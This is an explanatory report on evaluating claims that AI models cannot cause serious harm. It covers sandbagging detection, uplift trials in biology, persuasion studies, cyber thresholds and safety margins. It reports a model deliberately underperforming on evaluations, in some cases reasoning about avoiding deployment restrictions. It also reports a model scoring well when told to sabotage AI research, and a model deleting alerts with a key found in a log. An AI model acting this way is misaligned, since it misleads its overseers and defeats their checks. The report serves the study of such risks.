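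Outside testers bring different methods and have less to gain from a low score. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. It also received the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The guide makes an outsider less likely to use poor settings, but it may also pass on the developer's mistakes, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. METR's list of what it received does not include permission to fine-tune the model.

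OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also says that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving quite openly, which suggested that the company's monitoring worked. If a later model misbehaves less, an outside test before release could not show whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Telling these apart would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

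A developer sometimes brings out more of a model's ability than outside testers do. On ARC-AGI-3, the outside testers got the lower score, and the developer, which knew how it had trained the model, found settings that raised it. A safety case would be stronger if both tested the model and the developer used the higher result.

Evidence from inside a model could help because it does not depend on what the model writes. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the testers trained classifiers to recognise internal activity associated with dishonesty. The classifiers correctly flagged one of the underperforming models across many tasks, but they missed the other and gave false alarms on honest models with harmless quirks of style. The testers did not trust the correct signal enough to act on it.

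Some researchers now try to recover hidden skills by altering a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on 11 models trained to hide a skill, one such method worked about as well as fine-tuning. On five models that had only been told to underperform, it recovered between 24% and 100% of the lost performance. It was also fragile on a general reasoning model and made the answers less fluent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a more selective method, which alters particular components of a model and hardly affects its accuracy when it is answering honestly.

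The internal methods may add little in practice for now. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its techniques require access to the model's weights, and that anyone with that access can already use fine-tuning. In a safety case, they would be useful mainly as a second method with different weaknesses. But the evidence that fine-tuning and the internal methods work comes mainly from skills that researchers hid on purpose, so both may miss skills that are hidden in other ways.

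### When failure on an easier task is strong evidence

When a model fails a task much easier than the harmful one, the wide margin helps with all these errors at once. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 200 hours and includes an unavoidable ten-minute step. One model fails that step and others like it. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24. If testing had understated the first model's time horizon by that much, its true horizon would still be at most about four hours. If a second model had a measured horizon of 11.3 hours, the same error would mean a true horizon of about 271 hours, which is longer than the project.

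The factor of 24 comes from a single case and is not a known maximum, and a time horizon is a much less precise measure than a mass in kilograms. But with a gap that wide, the first developer can be right to dismiss the hazard even if its estimate of the model's ability is far off.

For a model's failure at an easier task to show that it can't carry out a harmful project, the project must require that task, as with any proxy task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics while scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. Most people would find the ARC-AGI-3 games far easier than the mathematics, but the model's failures at them did not mean that it could not solve the problem.

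The testers also need to know that their test can detect the skill. If a competent person and a stronger model both complete the task in the same setup, a broken exercise or a missing tool probably didn't cause the tested model's failure. The testers lack this evidence if no person or model has ever passed the test.

A model can deliberately fail easy tasks as well as hard ones. However, fine-tuning works best with good demonstrations, and these are easiest to obtain for easy tasks. A developer can have an ordinary specialist complete the ten-minute step a few dozen times, train the model on most of the results and test it on fresh examples. If the model still fails a step that the harm requires, and that other models pass in the same setup, the developer has strong evidence that it lacks the skill.

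Such evidence becomes harder to get as models improve. Once a model passes the easy tasks, its developer can point only to failures on hard ones. Demonstrations of hard tasks are scarce, and a change of harness or marking scheme could be enough to turn a failure into a pass.

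## What trials with human participants show about the help a model gives

A model may pass every written test of dangerous knowledge and still give people little practical help, because somebody has to turn its answers into a working attack. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet it remained unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. Researchers investigate this with uplift trials, which compare people who use a model with people who have only the resources they would otherwise have. If the difference is small, a developer can argue that the model gives too little help to matter, even if it scores well on written tests.

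### How an uplift trial works

The organisers assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the most determined might choose the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or their determination had helped.

The comparison group usually has access to the internet but not to AI. Anthropic says it uses this comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. People can now also use other companies' models. But if each developer gave its comparison group those models, every developer might truthfully report a small uplift even though the models together gave a lot of help.

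The organisers should also define success before they see the results, or they could pick whichever measure gives the answer they want. Success might mean completing an experiment or writing a plan that experts rate as workable, and a model may help much more with one than the other.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

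Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They had goals but no instructions or teacher. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

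Other measures favoured the model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone, and they did so about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, although they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

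### Why "no significant difference" does not set a limit

A significance test measures how surprising a trial's results would be if the models made no difference. Unsurprising results do not confirm that the models made no difference, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They later calculated that, because so few participants did so, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

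For a safety case, the top of the confidence interval matters most. The ratio of the completion rate with a model to the rate with the internet alone was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The interval for a typical task has the same upper end by coincidence.) If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 17% succeed with a model. The trial is compatible with that much help, although its best estimate is that slightly fewer people succeed with a model than without one.

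Treating a statistically non-significant result as evidence that a model lacks a capability would also reward developers for running poor trials. A developer could recruit ten people, find no significant difference and claim that its model was harmless.

### What an equivalence test would require

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, because researchers assume that the model gives a harmful amount of help unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. A full equivalence test would also rule out a large hindrance, but a safety case needs only an upper limit on the model's help.

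Before the trial, the developer would have to choose and justify M, the smallest uplift that would matter. It could then claim that the uplift was below M only if the whole confidence interval lay below M. The main result from Hong and colleagues would fail this test if M were 2 and pass if M were 3, so choosing M after seeing the data would make the test worthless.

Justifying M requires connecting a laboratory result to harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. The entire interval from Hong and colleagues is below five, but if a doubled risk of an outbreak is unacceptable, M must also be less than five. The forecast is also a judgement that could be wrong.

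The value of M must also suit the task. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone in the model group had succeeded, the ratio between the groups' success rates would have been only 1.8. A developer who set M at 2 for that task would be ruling out a result that no model could have produced.

When few people complete the work, a trial needs many participants to rule out that a model doubles the completion rate. Suppose 6.6% of people complete the work with or without a model, and the researchers accept a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a doubling. By a standard approximation, they would need about 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling it out. If 30% completed the work, they would need about 80 in each group. Researchers could raise the completion rate by choosing easier tasks, but those might be less relevant to the harm.

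### Why written tasks show larger effects

Other trials have found much larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval (2.8 to 7.9) is entirely above 1, so this result shows that the models helped.

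Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the probability by a smaller factor, which depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of that group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with a model, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% had succeeded, the figure with a model would have been about 82%, or 1.6 times the rate.

In a trial of Claude Opus 4 published in May 2025, Anthropic asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70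 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. With such small groups, one or two unusually able people could change these ratios considerably.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet.

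| Trial | Task | Models | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Several from mid-2025 | 1.42 times the probability of success at a typical task |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing instructions for an experiment | Leading models up to 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible version |
| Anthropic | Planning over up to two days | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times the score |
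| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology problems on a computer | Several from 2025 | 4.16 times the accuracy |

These trials can't be meaningfully ranked by the size of their multipliers, because each multiplier applies to a different quantity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word does not specify what researchers measured or how.

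The results are compatible because a model can supply most of a written plan, but a person in a laboratory must still handle equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Which trial matters more for a safety case depends on what the attacker lacks, since help with planning could be decisive for someone who already has practical skills.

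The UK AI Security Institute also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't show how much the model contributed, since five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks without one. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

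The framework that Gupta and colleagues propose comes closer to what a safety case needs, because researchers using it set their criteria in advance. In a trial run by Amazon, researchers used it to test planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, though experts sometimes rated the instructions as equal to an expert's in other fields too. Under the criteria, uplift counts as material only if it is statistically significant, so the lack of confirmed uplift in the other three fields does not establish an upper limit on uplift there.

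### Novices and skilled users

Most of these trials recruited novices, so they could miss help that only more skilled users can make use of. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, and that specialists in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill specific gaps in their knowledge.

Gupta and colleagues required most participants to have taken at least one relevant college course, but excluded people with a degree in the subject. Hong and colleagues found no differences by previous experience on the task of growing cells. But 84% of their participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so this result is weak evidence about trained biologists.

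Comparing averages can also miss a large effect on a few people. Suppose a model makes no difference to 95 people in a hundred but lets the other five do something they could not have done alone. A trial with 77 people in each group might easily miss this effect, although one such person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers could recruit participants with more skill, but there are fewer of them and their time costs more.

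### How quickly the results go out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and published the results six months later. The available models changed during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anyone who cites the trial in a safety case for a 2026 model must therefore argue from other evidence that the newer model gives no more help than the models in the trial.

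That argument depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked manual skill, more accurate written advice might make little difference. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. In their summary, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones. Part of what held novices back in 2025 may therefore have disappeared as models improved, though only a new trial could show whether novices would now succeed more often.

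Researchers have already run some trials with 2026 models. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluations, participants who wrote a virology protocol with Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The worse result for the newer Opus model may be due to chance or to differences between the participants, so small gaps are weak evidence of a difference between models. Because this was a writing task, it does not update the laboratory result.

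### Persuasion

Trials with recent models already contradict one possible claim of inability, that a model cannot persuade people better than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 online conversations. The study did not compare people with and without AI, but it is relevant to uplift because a campaigner could use a model instead of hiring persuaders.

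Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political issues and researched them in advance. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The interval is narrow because every conversation produced a measurement, whereas only nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial.

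In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI advantage seems to come from how much the models write. They replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A developer who limited a product in the same way would be relying on a control.

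These results do not show that a model could swing an election. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters may give a chatbot that much attention. Among those the researchers could re-survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer could still argue that a model cannot cause lasting political harm, but would need evidence about how many people it could reach and how often, rather than a claim that it is less persuasive than a skilled human.

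## How developers' claims of inability have fared as models improved

When developers release a highly capable model, they usually publish a judgement about whether it could help someone cause serious harm. They may claim that it cannot, concede that they cannot rule it out, or accept that it can. Between early 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave up several claims of inability, first in biology and then in cybersecurity.

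### Judgements about biology

In December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions reviewed the published work on AI and biological weapons. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, they concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". By April 2025, OpenAI thought its own models were approaching a high level of risk. Both judgements can be true, since a risk can be approaching without being immediate, but the review's conclusion was reassuring for only a few months.

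Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *System card* (2025) for the next model, Claude Opus 4, covers an uplift trial, expert red-teaming and several virology tests. Anthropic could not rule out from these results that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic added that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the next level of protection, so it replaced one claim of inability with another at a higher threshold.

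OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the agent as High, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it met this definition. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5. ailabwatch notes in *ChatGPT Agent* that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. Greater caution may therefore explain the new classification as much as greater ability does.

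Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, defines CB-1 as significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers novel ones.

| Model | Date | Published judgement | What it amounts to |
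|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | Does not need ASL-3 | Unable |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 as a precaution | Cannot rule out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High as a precaution | Cannot rule out |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | CB-1 likely crossed | Probably able, for known weapons |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1, but not CB-2 | Treated as able for known weapons, unable for novel ones |

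The test results behind such judgements often conflict. In November 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports a score of 77%, just below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but the model scored above the experts if its refusals were counted as correct answers. It also beat the median expert at solving problems in virology experiments, but scored below the median expert at finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

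OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is the right choice for estimating the upper limit of a model's capability, because refusal is a control and doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task.

Many of these tests also rely on written questions, and a good score on those may not mean that a model can help with practical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked questions, whose results are easy to compare and interpret, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that written advice cannot replace hands-on experience. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried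 out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a counterexample to any claim that nobody could succeed, though it doesn't show how often others would.

### Judgements about cyberattacks

In less than ten months, OpenAI went from claiming that its models were below one cybersecurity threshold to accepting that a model had crossed the next. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The model might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software weaknesses. A model is "Critical", the level above, if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

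OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* both place their models below High.

| Model | Date | Published judgement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Below High, but later models should cross it soon | Unable |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High as a precaution | Cannot rule out |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | May be Critical | Cannot rule out |
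| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical | Able |

For the lower threshold, OpenAI examined past attacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had needed three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It then chose a test for each skill. A model that fails any of the tests presumably lacks something that a severe attack needs. If a model passes all three, OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is High, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that passing does not prove it, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

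This is a good way to build a threshold because it is based on steps that every known route shares. Its weakness is that the known routes come from human attackers. Someone who can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply might need less consistency, because they could tolerate many failures, at least where nobody is watching for them.

The margin between the models was also small on some tests. One test had 34 challenges in breaking into web applications, and the models attempted each three times. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to be rated High, scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. That difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. The change was clearer on OpenAI's simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12.

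One of the three remaining failures is doubtful. The model was supposed to avoid setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but it found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and reached its target. OpenAI removed the flaw that had exposed the key, and the model failed from then on. Recording a failure is fair if the aim is to test the intended skill, but real networks also contain forgotten keys, so an inability argument would have to count the original success.

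Irregular, an outside security company, found a less even change. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses (72% against 75%), and it solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular used different software for the two models, so the comparison isn't exact. If OpenAI had relied on these results alone, it might have kept the older judgement.

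The evidence about Astra changed quickly although the model did not. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. The model had also combined several weaknesses in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. These demonstrations are strong evidence of ability, though deciding that they covered "many" critical systems still took some judgement.

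This record does not establish whether OpenAI's earlier judgements were correct when it made them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may well have been below High, even though the claim of inability did not carry over to its successors. Confirming the earlier judgements would require testing the old models again with newer tools.

### Who has to prove what

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it is describing its evidence, but readers can easily take it to mean that the model has the capability. When OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High, Fortune (2025) reported that the model could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence of this and had chosen the classification as a precaution.

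Suppose experts agree that a true score of 60 on some test would make a model dangerous. After allowing for errors in the test, they think one model's true score is between 50 and 75, so nobody has shown whether it can cause the harm. If the developer's rule is to add safeguards only once someone shows that a model can cause the harm, it can release this one without them. If its rule is to add safeguards unless it has shown that a model can't cause the harm, it has to add them.

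The choice of rule also affects how well developers test. Under the first rule, a vague test helps the developer, as a poorly run uplift trial does. Under the second, a vague test costs the developer money because it makes inability hard to prove.

In 2025 Anthropic's policy followed the second rule. It required the stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so an undecided result also led to the safeguards. OpenAI's three cyber tests fall between the two rules. A model that passes all three gets the safeguards without further proof, but a model that fails even one does not, though the failure may be due to the test rather than the model's ability.

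The second rule has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block legitimate questions, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow down people defending computer systems. A developer that applied the rule to every conceivable harm would have to guard against things that no model is close to doing. But when a hazard could kill very large numbers of people, leaving out a needed filter is much worse than adding an unnecessary one.

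Proving inability is also getting harder. In November 2025 Apollo Research thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming. Three months later it tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human specialists. Apollo Research noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. The tasks were short, took place in a closed environment, and did not test whether the model could hide what it had done.

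Apollo Research also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Outside testers now have direct evidence of behaviour that would make a low score misleading.

### What a developer loses with the claim

A developer that can no longer claim inability depends on its safeguards working everywhere the model runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms contractors used to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the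 filters also turned off logging, so nobody could later find a suspicious exchange without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had another model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, and it thinks other such gaps are now more likely.

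If the models had clearly been unable to help with a weapon, the gap would hardly have mattered. An inability argument that holds is valuable in practice because the inability protects people even from mistakes that nobody has noticed. Incidents during safety tests in 2026 undermined claims that relied on assumed isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites one of these incidents, at Hugging Face, as a reason for stronger containment.

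### The claim about novel weapons

Anthropic still claims that its models have not reached CB-2. It made that judgement about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. It described the Mythos 5 decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

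*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for one of these judgements. Anthropic relied mostly on experts, who found that the model lacked strategic judgement, did not produce ideas at an expert's level, and gave technical guidance with the wrong degree of confidence. The reviewers agree that the model is probably below CB-2, but they find the evidence thin:

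- Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.
- In a task about designing RNA sequences, the model could use a million tokens, which are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score.
- Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.
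- It reported no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

Nobody has quantified the margin, because the experts' opinions provide no scale for measuring it. Anthropic's own description of the Mythos 5 judgement suggests that the margin is narrow, so a small change in the experts' judgement could reverse the conclusion. The lack of outside checking therefore matters more than it would for a weak model.

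The threshold has also changed. CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. On a plain reading, those models might have met the old definition.

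Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The older phrase was vague, and experts can more easily test whether a model replaces a specialist than whether its help is "significant". thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model replaces scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. A model that saved each of five specialists half their time would replace none of them, but it might let them finish a project they would otherwise have abandoned. Whoever is right, a developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it should also publish the result under the old wording. Criticality specialists do not face this problem because a critical mass is a physical quantity.

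If the CB-2 judgement is mistaken, the public would still have some protection, because Anthropic already applies safeguards for CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer. The CB-2 judgement matters most for the people who get Mythos 5.1. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

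### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 when the institute tested it again.

A model that completes half the steps on average may be close to completing them all. If every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt, a model needs a success rate of about 95% per step to average 16 of the 32 steps, 96% to finish three times in ten and 98% to finish six times in ten. An improvement of three percentage points per step would then let it finish most of the time, so a developer who saw it get only halfway might overestimate how far it had to go. Real steps differ in difficulty, though. If every attempt stopped at the same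 hard step, the model might need a new skill rather than a little more reliability, so testers should report where the attempts ended as well as the average.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the first complete attack disproved any claim that the model could not carry one out.

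A claim about real networks needs more evidence. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as the Mythos models on the institute's ranges. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access, and noted that its simulations have no active defenders. A developer could still argue that a model would fail against a well-defended network, but that argument would depend partly on a control, namely the defenders.

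### How long a margin lasts

If a model's ability grows steadily, its developer can estimate when a margin will run out. Let M be the threshold divided by the measured ability, E the factor by which the test understates the true ability, and d the time in which ability doubles. The margin then lasts for:

t = d × log₂(M ÷ E)

If the test is accurate, an eightfold margin is used up after three doublings of ability. If ability doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the length of software tasks that models can complete, the margin lasts a year.

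| Measured margin | Test understates ability by | Doubling every four months | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | 12 months | 9 months |
| 8 | A factor of 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 8 | A factor of 4 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 8 | A factor of 8 or more | None left | None left |

If a test underestimates a model's ability, the developer has less time than the result suggests before models reach the threshold. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, and an error that large equals about 18 months of progress if ability doubles every four months. To allow for such an error and still have a year left, a developer would need a threshold 192 times the measured ability (24 for the error, multiplied by 8 for a year of doublings).

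The calculation makes sense only if the threshold is measured on the same scale as the test. Nobody knows how many hours of software work correspond to designing a novel virus, so the formula gives no date for CB-2. The trend may also speed up, or the threshold may fall if someone publishes a missing piece of knowledge or sells a useful tool.

METR made an argument of this form in November 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. Even assuming what it considered fast progress, METR thought further development was unlikely to raise this to 20 hours within six months unless the trend broke. It also argued that the harms in question, such as AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, would require abilities well beyond 20-hour tasks.

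The model's successors would have had to double in ability about every two months to reach 20 hours in six months from that starting point. They would have needed to double only every three and a half months if the model had started at nearly six hours, the top of METR's confidence interval. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave 11.3 hours by its usual method, so the forecast seems to have held. But the upper end of that estimate was 40 hours, and the two tests may not be exactly comparable. The argument was sound mainly because METR gave it an expiry date and set the dangerous level far above the figure it was forecasting.

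### When developers test again

A margin is useful only if the developer tests again before it runs out. In 2025 Anthropic required new tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* defines this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests, but Anthropic ran some anyway.

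Anthropic's February 2026 version of the policy relies less on fixed thresholds. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects the last report. This suits evidence that no longer gives a clear yes or no, but it leaves more to the company's judgement and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a claim of inability has lapsed.

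OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. A test just before release is therefore too late for the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026, once it could no longer rule out that the model had reached Critical.

Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

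If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months. A developer that starts with a measured margin of eight would have a margin of about 2.8 left when the next test is due at six months, enough to cover an error of up to that factor if the first test understated the model's ability. A developer that starts with a margin of two would use it up after four months, two months before the next test is due.
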